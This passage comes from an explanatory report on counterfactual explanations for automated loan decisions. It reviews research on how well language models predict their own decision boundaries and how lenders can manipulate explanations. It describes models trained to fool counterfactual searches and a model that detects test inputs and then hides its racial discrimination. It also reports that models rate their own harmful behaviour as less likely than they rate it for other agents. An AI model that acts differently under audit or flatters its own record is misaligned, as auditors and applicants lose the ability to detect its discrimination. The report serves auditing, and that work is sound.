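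They tested each counterfactual twice, once in a fresh context and once in the same conversation, where the model could still see its original answer and the request for a counterfactual. The table shows the percentage of counterfactuals that produced the intended answer.

| Model | DiscrimEval, fresh | DiscrimEval, same conversation | FolkTexts, fresh | FolkTexts, same conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
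| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90 | 77 | 67 | 99 |
| Mistral 7B | 86 | 73 | 68 | 99 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84 | 90 | 53 | 99 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 84 | 67 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 84 | 66 | 34 | 50 |

The seventh model, Gemma 2 9B, seldom produced a counterfactual for either dataset.

A lender that checked Mistral Small's FolkTexts counterfactuals in the conversation that produced them would have found 99% valid, but only 53% were valid in a fresh context, which is what an applicant who reapplies gets. In the original conversation, the model can stay consistent with what it has just written.

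The models did worst on school mathematics. Llama 3.1 70B correctly solved a problem whose answer was 16. When asked to change the problem so that the answer was 25, it wrote one whose correct answer was 22, then answered it with 26. Counterfactuals for a loan decision that depends on a debt ratio could fail in the same way.

Validity was lower in this experiment than in the unconstrained test with o3 and the others, where models often jumped to an extreme value. Both results may reflect the same trade-off between validity and small edits, since many models here made fairly small edits without being told to.

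The evidence on whether larger models do better is mixed. Llama 3.3 70B far outperformed the smaller Llama model, while Mistral Small did slightly worse than Mistral 7B. Kalyvas and colleagues found a much clearer trend in film reviews and pairs of sentences, where the share of valid counterfactuals rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. But a model can often reverse its verdict on a film review by replacing "terrible" with "great", which doesn't require finding a number at which its answer switches.

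### Asking about race or gender

An applicant may want to know whether the lender would have approved her if it had not known her race. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can answer such questions about itself. They used 65 decisions about people, including loans and promotions, and varied the person's race and gender to make 520 prompts. They also ran each decision with race and gender removed, which showed what the model would have decided without them.

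They measured answers in *logits*, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no". Adding race and gender moved GPT-4.1's answer by 3.85 logits on average, enough to turn an even chance of approval into 98%. When they told GPT-4.1 to estimate what it would have decided without knowing race and gender, its estimate was 9.24 logits from the answer it gave when that information was left out. For a small Qwen model, the two gaps were 1.34 and 5.46 logits. Both models' ordinary answers were therefore closer to the the answers they gave without race and gender than their estimates were.

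Showing the models a version of the text without race and gender did not solve the problem, because the original was still in the conversation. Christian and Mazor then gave them a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. If the prompt leaves out the right details, the copy's answer shows what the model would actually decide without them, but the model is then re-running the decision instead of just describing it. Even when told to estimate their decision without the information, GPT-4.1 used the tool only 35% of the time and Qwen 8%.

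A lender therefore shouldn't tell an applicant that her race made no difference just because the model says so.

### Explanations that improve prediction

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, although two of them had also worked on *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*. They asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs, a property called *counterfactual simulatability*.

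Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases that differed in at most two features. Most came from real datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and some were moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each model answered the first case in a pair and explained its answer. Five other language models, the predictors, saw the first case and the answer, and each guessed how the model would answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.

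The *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.5% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain was 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, so the NSG was 34.7%. Across the 18 models, the NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. Even perfect explanations could not achieve an NSG of 100%, because models sometimes change their answers by chance. For one of the Qwen models, this randomness limited the NSG to 77.8%, but its explanations reached only 35.6%.

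In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

NSG also varied by subject, from 6.0% on the moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. On the moral dilemmas, predictions were clearly worse with Gemma 3 12B's explanations than without them. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. This suggests that the models had trouble describing how they used the most relevant facts.

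Explanations helped partly by correcting a bias: without them, the predictors too often predicted that changing a case would change the answer. One predictor made this mistake in 35% of the cases where the answer had stayed the same, and explanations reduced that to 18%. Stronger predictors made it less often and gained only about 5 points of accuracy from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for weaker ones.

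### Human readers gained confidence but little accuracy

All of these predictors were language models, and people may use explanations differently. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no trivia questions. The volunteers saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then guessed how GPT-4 would answer an altered question. They guessed first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it.

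Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, a difference of 14 correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Language models doing a similar task gained about 15 to 30 percentage points, although part of that gain may come from the models guessing in cases where they had previously declined to guess.

The volunteers did best when the explanation stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. But an explanation could also lead them away from a correct guess. In one case, GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and this led a volunteer to predict the wrong answer to a question about police officers.

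This study was small and tested an old model on trivia questions, and some of the added confidence may have come from repeating each question. But more confidence without more accuracy would be especially harmful to a refused applicant, who might spend a year saving towards a figure she has no good reason to believe.

### How an explanation can help and still misplace the edge

The favourable and unfavourable results are compatible because they come from measuring different things. Leaving chance aside, suppose the model approves the applicant's letter if her savings are €7,000 or more. Its explanation is, "With savings of €5,000, I would have approved." An observer tries to predict its decisions on ten versions of the letter, with savings from €1,000 to €10,000 in steps of €1,000.

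Without the explanation, the observer might expect a refusal every time and be right about six letters. With it, the observer expects approval from €5,000 up and is wrong only about the letters with €5,000 and €6,000. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, an NSG of 50%, which is higher than any of the 18 models achieved overall. However, if the applicant saves exactly €5,000, the lender will refuse her again.

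An average over nearby cases gives most of its weight to cases that are not right at the edge. But the applicant will aim for the edge because she has no reason to save more than she needs, so she is especially likely to end up where the explanation is wrong.

The favourable study by Mayne and colleagues would also miss errors of this kind, because it grouped numbers into categories, such as a monthly salary below $3,000, and so could not test whether an explanation placed an edge correctly within a category. They also acknowledge that NSG is an average and may not give enough assurance where the worst case matters. A lender could reasonably use a model's explanation to learn which facts tend to matter, but it should not copy a figure from that explanation into a notice.

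### Whether models know themselves better than others do

If a model had special access to its own workings, its explanations might reveal something an outside observer could not work out. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. A model with no access to the one it was explaining still provided around nine-tenths of the benefit.

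*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets earlier experiments similarly. It concludes that models predict their own behavior better than other models do because the predictor and the model being predicted have the same learned concepts, but that this does not show that models are explicitly aware of how they process information.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found even less self-knowledge. It is the closest test on more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often each model showed certain behaviors under different conditions, such as dropping a correct answer when a user objected, and then asked the model to predict those rates.

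The correlation between predicted and actual rates was only 0.04, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. Giving the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" instead of themselves gave 0.28, so their predictions were no less accurate when the question didn't mention them. The leading models predicted themselves no better than the smaller ones did.

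One of the nine tests measured demographic bias with the DiscrimEval decisions. Models differed widely on this test, so real self-knowledge could have shown in their predictions. But even when the models saw the exact questions, the correlation was 0.26 whether they predicted their own behaviour or that of AI agents in general.

The models' predictions about themselves were also too favourable. They predicted rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. If the same tendency applies to loan decisions, a model is most likely to be wrong when an applicant asks whether it discriminated against her.

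These were predictions of overall rates rather than explanations of single decisions, which may be why they did not show the small advantage that Mayne and colleagues measured. Neither study tested whether newer models can find the exact value at which a decision changes. They may well do better, especially if they reason at length about each candidate value, but the lack of progress in general self-prediction is a reason not to assume so.

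Blandfort and Pawar gave a record of each model's past behaviour both to the model itself and to an outside model, Claude Sonnet 4. The outside model made better predictions, with a correlation of 0.28 against the model's own 0.19. A lender that wants a cheap forecast of a range might therefore do better to give its records of past decisions to another model than to ask the deciding model about itself.

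### Training models to predict themselves

If models are bad at this because training never rewards it, training could be changed to reward it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built an automated system that finds a surprising behaviour, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how each edit changes the behaviour's frequency. They used the results to train two Qwen models to answer yes or no to whether a given edit would change their behaviour.

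The training improved the models' predictions of their own behaviour, and the improvement carried over to new behaviours and a different source of prompts. Afterwards the models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, an outside model that had only read the conversation. In a further test, a model trained on another model's record predicted that model's behaviour as well as that model did after the same training. Models can apparently learn to predict themselves from evidence about their behaviour, but another model can learn as much from the same evidence.

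This kind of training would need changes before it could help with outcome ranges. Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing the behaviour if it moved the frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the move was 15 points or less, leaving out everything in between. An edit that raised the applicant's approval rate from 5% to 40% would therefore not appear in the training data, even though such edits show where the middle band of her range begins.

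They also trained models to write full explanations. On new cases, these helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained specific counterfactuals that sounded confident and were often wrong. A notice based on such explanations could be more persuasive than one from an untrained model without being more accurate.

Training can also change the behaviour that the model is learning to describe. Blandfort and Pawar found that models trained on their own records partly described the models they used to be. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a way to reduce this problem. They trained models to explain how their answers would change without a certain cue, such as a hint from the user, and added a penalty, weighted by λ, for changes in ordinary behaviour:

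loss = explanation error + λ × change in behaviour

With the penalty, the model's behaviour still shifted a little, but its explanations mostly changed to match. When the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

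This could help a lender that regularly updates its model, because the explanations might stay accurate without new training data each time. But the evidence so far concerns removing a single cue, mostly in a model with 8 billion parameters. Guo and colleagues did not train models to name the income or savings at which a decision switches.

### Using the model's answer as a first guess

A lender can still use the opposite errors that models make to save some work. It could ask the model for any change that would have led to approval and, in a separate conversation, for the smallest such change. If the answers are savings of €20,000 and €3,000, the first is probably too high and the second too low, so the amount needed for approval is likely to lie between them.

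The lender then re-runs the decision on both letters. If the model usually refuses at €3,000 and usually approves at €20,000, three more letters would narrow the gap from €17,000 to about €2,100, with each letter testing the middle of the remaining gap. At 20 runs per letter, the search would take 100 runs. It works only if higher savings never make approval less likely, and the lender should stop early if the search reaches a value where the model approves about half the time.

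## Checking whether the range has been manipulated

An honest lender can give the applicant a wrong range because its search is weak or because a language model misjudges its own boundary. A dishonest lender can mislead her on purpose, in three ways:

- training the model so that the usual search finds convenient counterfactuals
- choosing a convenient counterfactual from many true ones
- describing a model other than the one that decided

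The best-studied motive for manipulation is *fairwashing*, making an unfair model look fair. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou, 2023) adds others, including profit. For example, a bank that earns money from savings accounts might tell refused applicants to save more when staying longer in their jobs would also have been enough.

### Training a model to fool the search

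Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, were the first to train models for this purpose. They exploited a weakness in searches that follow a slope downhill, like the one Wachter and colleagues proposed. Such a search starts from the person's data and stops at the bottom of the first valley it reaches. A points formula has only one valley, but a neural network can have many, and the nearest approved input may lie in a valley the search never enters.

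The owner of a neural network can shape these valleys to control where the search ends. In the attack, a search that starts from a man's real data finds a change about as large as the one women need. If his data is slightly altered first, for instance with his age changed by half a year, the search finds a much smaller change. An auditor who runs the search on the real data concludes that the model treats men and women alike. But the lender alters the data this way whenever a man asks for advice, which gives men an easier way to get a loan.

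Training has two stages. The first searches for an accurate model and a small alteration to people's data that makes the model approve members of the favoured group it had refused. The second keeps the alteration fixed and adjusts the model, rewarding accuracy and two properties of the distance between a person's data and the counterfactual. The average distance should be equal for the two groups on their real data, and the distance should be small for the favoured group after the alteration.

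In one test, the model predicted violent crime in US communities from 99 features, and the favoured group was communities without a Black majority. The table shows average costs for four search methods. The sparse version tries to change fewer features, the prototype method looks for realistic counterfactuals, and DiCE generates several different ones.

| Search method | Majority-Black communities | Other communities | Other communities after the alteration | Times cheaper |
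|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1 |
| Sparse version | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 | 2.3 |
| Prototypes | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 | 2.6 |
| DiCE | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 | 4.5 |

Most of these models would pass an audit that compared the two groups, though a careful auditor might question the 16% gap under DiCE. On a German credit dataset, with men as the favoured group, the alteration reduced the size of the changes men needed to make by a factor of 1.8 to 2.2. Accuracy on the crime data fell from 81.2% to as low as 77.9%, although the paper describes the attack as having no effect on accuracy.

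Slack and colleagues also tried three defences on the crime data. Adding random noise to the starting point worked best. Even a model trained against the noisy search made the required changes only 1.2 times smaller, and its accuracy was just 75.3%. Limiting the features that the search could change also weakened the attack, but the excluded features might be the ones that would reveal discrimination. A network with a quarter of the parameters left much less room for manipulation, but its accuracy dropped from about 80% to 72%.

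The attack assumes that the owner knows which search the auditor will use. Slack and colleagues left open whether the attack would work against a different search, or with decision trees instead of neural networks.

Later work suggests that better searches will not completely solve the problem. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, describes a proof that for any explanation method that meets certain natural conditions, someone can construct data and an unfair model that the method cannot distinguish from a fair one.

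In *Fair Recourse for All*, Ezzeddine, Ammar and colleagues (2026) try to make the explanations themselves fair by training a generator to offer comparable counterfactuals to similar people and to different groups. This may help applicants, but it could make auditing harder. If the generator is trained to suggest equally difficult changes to both groups, finding equal difficulty no longer shows that the model treats the groups alike.

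An outcome range resists the attack if the lender tests every value, because the result doesn't depend on where a search starts. For example, a lender that tests all 401 incomes between €20,000 and €60,000 will find any approval among them. But the hidden approvals may require small changes to many features at once, and a range that varies one feature at a time could miss them. In the attack on Wachter and colleagues' search, the alteration to the crime data added up to only 0.8 standard deviations across all the features.

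### Choosing among true counterfactuals

A lender doesn't need a specially trained model, because most people have many true counterfactuals. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, imagine a 30-year-old woman with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job. A lender refuses her and finds five changes that would each have got her the loan, including these three:

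| Changed application | Features changed | Rescaled distance |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, permanent job, aged 31 | 3 | 1.025 |
| Income of €30,000, permanent job, aged 35 | 3 | 1.500 |

The lender's rule is to report the counterfactual that changes the fewest features, which would reveal that gender affects the decision. The lender therefore switches to a distance measure that puts all features on a common scale. By that measure, the counterfactual in which the applicant has a permanent job is slightly closer, so the lender reports that one instead. Both rules are reasonable, and an auditor sees only the one the lender discloses.

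Hinns and colleagues call an explanation *cherry-picked* if it is not the best one under the rule the lender actually used. By this definition, a lender that had sincerely chosen the distance measure from the start could send the same notice without cherry-picking, even though the woman would know just as little about the role of her gender.

A full range can also hide the use of a protected trait. Suppose the invented lender secretly gives men six extra points. The applicant still has 34 points, and everything in her notice about income, savings, loans and time in the job remains true. Even a table of her outcomes for every combination of those four facts would look the same. But a man with the same four facts would have 40 points and get the loan. The range doesn't reveal this because it holds "with everything else unchanged", including her gender.

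In *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024) measured how much choice providers have over which features an explanation includes. They ran ten counterfactual methods, as well as SHAP and anchors, on 40 datasets and two kinds of model, producing 192,000 explanations. On average, 99.6% of a dataset's features were absent from at least one of a person's counterfactuals, so a provider could leave out almost any feature by switching methods. Including a chosen feature was harder, but 62% to 63% of features appeared in at least one counterfactual.

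The 99.6% figure is less alarming than it looks, because methods that change only a few features leave out most features anyway, and the figure covers only one feature at a time. A provider that wanted to hide race, sex and age together would have fewer explanations to choose from.

Their example of a Native American woman shows the opposite danger, a counterfactual that mentions a trait unnecessarily. A model predicted that she earned less than $50,000 a year. Nine methods found a counterfactual for her, and six of them changed her race or sex. But some of these methods copy the data of a real person who got the other prediction, including race. Another method changed the prediction by changing only her capital gains. An auditor has to change race alone to find out whether it affects the prediction.

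Providers don't have to switch methods to get an explanation that suits them. Goethals and colleagues point out that they can adjust a method's settings or, if the method has a random component, rerun it until it produces a suitable explanation. Every explanation obtained this way is technically correct.

Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could notice manipulation. They used DiCE to explain income predictions, sometimes preventing it from changing sensitive features, and repeated this with many random seeds. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted explanations changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones, so they were not always visibly worse.

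In another test, the auditor had the provider's full code and its stated rule, but the provider had secretly avoided the features sex, relationship and marital status. None of the first 10 cases broke the stated rule, but 8 of the first 100 did. At that rate, an auditor who checks 10 random cases has a 43% chance of finding no violations, and would need to check 36 for a 95% chance of catching the provider.

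### Describing a different model

A lender can also calculate an accurate range for the wrong model, such as a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the real one. Suppose a lender's real model requires an income of €37,000 from men and €43,000 from women, while its surrogate requires €37,000 from everyone. If women who earn between these amounts make up 5% of applicants, the surrogate matches 95% of the real decisions, and the lender can truthfully call it a close imitation.

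A woman who earns €31,000 then receives a notice giving €37,000 as the income she would have needed. This figure is consistent with her refusal, so she will discover that it is false only if she reaches €37,000 and the lender refuses her again. In the Austrian case, CK could tell that something was wrong because the score she received contradicted the refusal.

Many surrogates can imitate a model equally well and still differ in how fair they look. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2021) proposes measuring how widely their apparent fairness varies. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) compares how well the surrogate imitates the model for different groups. In the example, if half the applicants are women, the surrogate would match every decision about men but only 90% of those about women. Such a gap is suspicious but doesn't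 prove manipulation, since a surrogate built in good faith can also imitate the model better for one group than another.

An auditor who can run the real model can test the range more directly by entering the promised changes and checking the result. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) generated counterfactuals for a typical person in a German credit dataset using one kind of model, then tried them on another. Fewer than half still worked, even though both models had made the same decision about the person. An auditor would therefore often be able to detect that a range had been generated with a different model.

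A lender could try to defeat this test with a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. Slack and colleagues built one in *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021). It decided purely by race for realistic inputs, but by an irrelevant feature for the artificial inputs that LIME creates to explain a model. LIME consistently identified the irrelevant feature as the basis for the decisions, while the model still discriminated against real people. Changing one income figure in a real application is harder to recognize as a test, but an auditor who enters odd combinations of facts could be misled in the same way.

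### When the lender and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations generated after a decision cannot serve the law's purposes when the provider and the recipient have opposed interests. People need a true explanation to contest a decision or get a better one later, but a lender would prefer an explanation that gives them no grounds for a challenge. A complicated model usually has no single true reason for its decision, so the lender can choose among many explanations. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 counterfactuals for each person in the German credit data, which has only 20 features. No outsider can prove that the lender should have chosen a different one. Barocas and colleagues had already warned that this choice gives decision makers unchecked power.

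According to Bordt and colleagues, an examiner who can check the explanation doesn't need it, because checking it requires being able to run the model, and she can then look for discrimination directly. They expect much of their criticism not to apply to models simple enough to understand directly, though they knew of no research on such models in disputes.

This argument applies only partly to an outcome range. Once someone has fixed the features and values to test, only one range is correct, and a single refusal in the "approved" part proves the notice wrong. (With a language model, the test is whether approval rates match.) But the lender can still choose which features and values to include, and the six extra points for men show how much it can hide that way. For the argument not to apply at all, someone other than the lender must make that choice.

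The claim that explanations are redundant is convincing for discrimination, which an examiner can look for across thousands of applications, but much weaker for individual mistakes. If the lender has an applicant's income wrong, an examiner who tests the model for bias won't discover it. The applicant can, and she needs the range to see whether the mistake changed her result.

Lenders and applicants also share some interests. Lenders make money from people who repay, so a lender would often welcome back a refused applicant whose income has risen. It has little reason to lie to her about the income she needs, but if it gives men extra points, it has a strong reason to hide that.

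### Whether readers notice discrimination

Even an honest explanation exposes discrimination only if someone recognizes it. *Discrimination Exposed?* (Skirzynski, Danks and Ustun, 2025) examines how reliable explanations are for detecting discrimination. An experiment in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations helped people recognize unfairness when a model used a protected trait directly, but not when it used a *proxy*, a different feature closely linked to the trait. Explanations also made people's decisions less equal between men and women, even though those people had become better at recognizing that the model was unfair.

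Giving people more information can make them more likely to follow a discriminatory model. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), each participant made eight predictions with the help of such a model. Those in a group called "Everything" followed the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the others. They also trusted it more than the baseline group did.

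A faithful explanation may also be poor at revealing bias. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) tested explanations of language models that detect hate speech and found no clear link between how faithful an explanation was and how well it identified racial bias. An auditor who has confirmed that a range is accurate therefore has to check for discrimination separately.

### Checks for an auditor

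Four checks cover most of these tricks, but each has gaps.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it would miss | Can the affected person do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay the person's case and other inputs in the range | A false range or a swapped model | Facts the lender left out; a model that recognizes tests | Only by reapplying |
| Choose the nearby inputs independently | Convenient choices of features and values; approvals the lender's search missed | Anything outside the auditor's own choice | Only if the lender lets her try out changes |
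| Log every model version | A model swapped after the decision | A false log; an unfair model, correctly logged | No |
| Test traits the notice omits | Direct use of sex, race or age | Discrimination through proxies | No, but she can compare notices with other people |

An auditor who replays cases should start with real past decisions, which a model cannot easily classify as tests. The auditor can then try random inputs from the part of the range that is supposed to lead to approval. But as Hinns and colleagues stress, reproducing an explanation shows only that the stated procedure could have produced it. The lender may have tried ten other procedures without disclosing them.

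To reduce this freedom, they want regulators and industries to agree in advance on the method, the permitted changes, the random seeds and the amount of computation. For outcome ranges, a banking regulator could prescribe the features and step sizes that every lender must use. The attack by Slack and colleagues points to a risk in this proposal, because a lender that knows the auditor's method can train its model to defeat it. The regulator could publish the rules but keep the test inputs secret until the lender has handed over its model. This secrecy is unnecessary if the auditor can test every input in the region.

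A useful log records the model, prompt, threshold and settings for each decision. The lender can also deposit a *cryptographic hash* of the model file with a third party on the day of the decision. The hash is a short code calculated from the file, and any later change to the file would produce a different code. The auditor should still check that the logged model reproduces real decisions from that day, because a lender could log one model and use another. If the lender rents a language model from another company, it may have no file to hash and may have to rely on that company's version number.

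An auditor can sometimes test an omitted trait very quickly. In the example of the invented lender, changing only "female" to "male" would turn the applicant's refusal into an approval on the first run. In a letter to a language model, the auditor would also have to change the applicant's name and any other details that reveal her gender.

But if the model never sees gender and instead penalizes part-time work, which more women than men do, this test finds nothing. The auditor then needs to compare outcomes for men and women across many applications, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, and ask whether the lender has a good reason for any difference.

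### What the applicant can do alone

Without access to the model, the applicant can check whether the lender has her data right and whether her refusal fits the range. She can also make the suggested change and reapply, but this may take years, and the lender can reply that it has since changed its model. She would need the log to check whether this is true.

She can learn more by comparing notices with other people. If a man with the same income, savings, loans and time in the job got the loan, something missing from her notice must have affected the decision, unless the lender changed its model in between or the outcome depends partly on chance. Hinns and colleagues suggest that groups of applicants or journalists could pool explanations this way. They consider it nearly impossible to prove cherry-picking from explanations alone, although pooled explanations can sometimes disprove a lender's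 account of its model. For example, if higher incomes help women but hurt men, the lender cannot be using a simple points formula.

Such comparisons take time and contacts that many refused applicants don't have. *From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which considers hiring and credit scoring, likewise argues that using explanations to detect bias depends on the recipients' resources.

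The applicant can also ask the lender directly whether it would have approved her application if she were a man and everything else were the same. The lender may decline to answer, since the CJEU did not specify which data a company has to vary. But if it answers "no" and an auditor later finds the six extra points, the lender can't defend itself by saying everything it told her was true.

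## Whether applicants can game the system with the range

An applicant might use a range to mislead the lender. If she knows that an income of €37,000 is enough to get the loan, she may find a way to reach it that doesn't make her any more likely to repay. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) notes that decision makers often give this worry as a reason for keeping their models secret.

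### Gaming and improvement

*Gaming* means changing an input to get a better outcome without changing what the model is meant to measure, which for a lender is whether someone will repay. Suppose the invented lender also gave three points for a landline phone because customers with landlines have repaid more reliably. An applicant who has one installed gains three points but is no safer a borrower. If she instead pays off one of her loans, she gains four points and has less to pay each month, so she probably is a safer borrower, and the change counts as an improvement rather than gaming.

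Hardt and colleagues define gaming as using methods that break no rules but give someone an unintended advantage. Their example is a school that selects students by the number of books in their parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Once parents know the criterion, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

Applicants can change the same feature by improving their finances or by gaming the system. An applicant can raise her bank balance by saving for a year, which gives her a cushion if she loses her job, or by borrowing €3,000 from her brother for the day of the application, which doesn't. A range that gives only the required balance doesn't distinguish between the two.

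### A threshold that everyone knows

Hardt and colleagues model gaming as a two-step game called *strategic classification*. The decision maker first publishes a rule. Each person then changes their input if the better outcome is worth more to them than the change costs. Acceptance counts as 1 and refusal as −1, so a person who would be refused changes their input whenever they can gain acceptance at a cost below 2. The decision maker wants its decisions to be right about people as they were before they changed their inputs.

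Suppose a loan is worth €1,000 to every applicant, scores are whole numbers, and each extra point costs €200 in money and effort. The lender wants to lend to people whose original score is at least 40. If it publishes that threshold, everyone with 36 to 39 points will raise their score to 40, because doing so costs at most €800. Someone with 35 points won't, because five points would cost as much as the loan is worth. The lender's best response is to raise the threshold to 44.

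| Original score | Threshold of 40, secret | Threshold of 40, public | Threshold of 44, public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 or less | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| 36 to 39 | Refused | Approved after spending €200 to €800 | Refused |
| 40 to 43 | Approved | Approved | Approved after spending €200 to €800 |
| 44 or more | Approved | Approved | Approved |

With a public threshold of 44, the lender serves the same people as it did when the threshold was secret, but some of them now have to pay for a result they used to get for free. The invented applicant, with 34 points, gets no loan in any of the three cases. Her notice is also out of date, because an income of €37,000 is no longer enough.

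Applicants are more likely to game a precise range than a vague one. If every notice overstated the necessary change by three points, only people with 39 points would still find gaming worthwhile. But this would also discourage people willing to make a real improvement.

Finding the best shifted threshold is easy if how hard a change is depends in a simple way on where a person starts and ends, but it is NP-hard in general. Hardt and colleagues tried their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian website, half of them spam, and simulated how spammers would respond. The method was more accurate than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed it only a little and the estimate of how hard it was for them to change their reviews was partly wrong.

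This model suits spam filtering well, since a spammer who rewrites a message is still a spammer. It is less suited to loans, because the correct decision is defined by the applicant's original input. If an applicant pays off her debts and the lender then approves her, the approval counts as a mistake.

### Rewarding improvement takes causal knowledge

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate the two kinds of response. Let Y be the quality that the decision maker cares about, such as ability to repay. The improvement that a rule encourages is

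I = (average Y after people respond to the rule) − (average Y before)

The rule encourages improvement if I is above zero, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

Their example is a company that hires programmers partly for their contributions to open-source software. Rewarding contributions will raise applicants' skill if contributing makes people better programmers, but not if skilled programmers merely tend to contribute more. The company's records could look the same in both cases.

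Miller and colleagues prove that this difficulty is unavoidable. Anyone with a general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could work out which features cause which by applying the method to a series of design problems. A lender therefore can't avoid the causal question by collecting more records of who repaid. The lender can use common sense to answer it for some features, such as monthly debt payments, but probably not for time in the job.

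Dropping every feature that doesn't cause repayment is also too crude a remedy. Suppose a lender scores people only on whether they pay their phone bill on time, which reflects how well they manage money but does little to change it. If keeping a budget is the easiest way to pay on time, the rule will still produce better borrowers. Miller and colleagues give a mathematical example in which changing the cause and its symptom together takes less effort than changing the symptom alone.

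### Choosing explanations for the lender's benefit

A lender that expects people to respond can also choose its explanations accordingly. In *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020) let the lender send each refused person one counterfactual, which the person follows if the better chance of a loan is worth the effort. The lender's expected gain from approving someone with features x is

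P(repays | x) − γ

where γ is the repayment rate at which it breaks even.

Suppose γ is 0.90 and an applicant is willing to make either of two changes. The easy one would raise her chance of repaying to 0.91, and the hard one would raise it to 0.96. The lender gains 0.01 from the easy change and 0.06 from the hard one, so it tells her about the hard one. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez defend this on the grounds that she ends up in better financial health. That may be so, but she might prefer to decide for herself, and a full outcome range would show her both changes.

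If the lender can adjust its decision rule too, the most profitable rule refuses some people who are above the break-even point, because a refusal will push them to improve further. An applicant with a 0.92 chance of repaying could fairly object to being refused for that reason.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez simulated how people would respond to explanations, using data from the online lender LendingClub and from a bank's credit card customers. The decision maker earned more with their explanations than by keeping the system secret or by offering the counterfactuals that required the least effort. They suggest that this might persuade reluctant companies to be more open. But on the credit card data, better explanations alone led few people to improve, partly because nobody can erase a history of overdue payments. The method also chose no explanations for customers over 60 until the researchers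 required some for every age group.

The gain from openness depends on the strong assumption that someone who acquires a set of features will repay as reliably as people who already had them. This assumption rules out gaming, since it implies that an applicant who has just installed a landline is as reliable as long-standing landline customers. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez accept that the assumption probably fails in practice.

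### Advice that makes people better borrowers

König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, don't make this assumption. Their method looks for the cheapest action a that is likely to make the person deserve the better outcome:

minimize cost(a) subject to P(Y = 1 | x, do(a)) ≥ q

Here x is the person's current data, Y = 1 means that she would actually repay, do(a) means that she takes action a, and q is a required probability such as 0.95. An ordinary counterfactual only has to make the model approve her.

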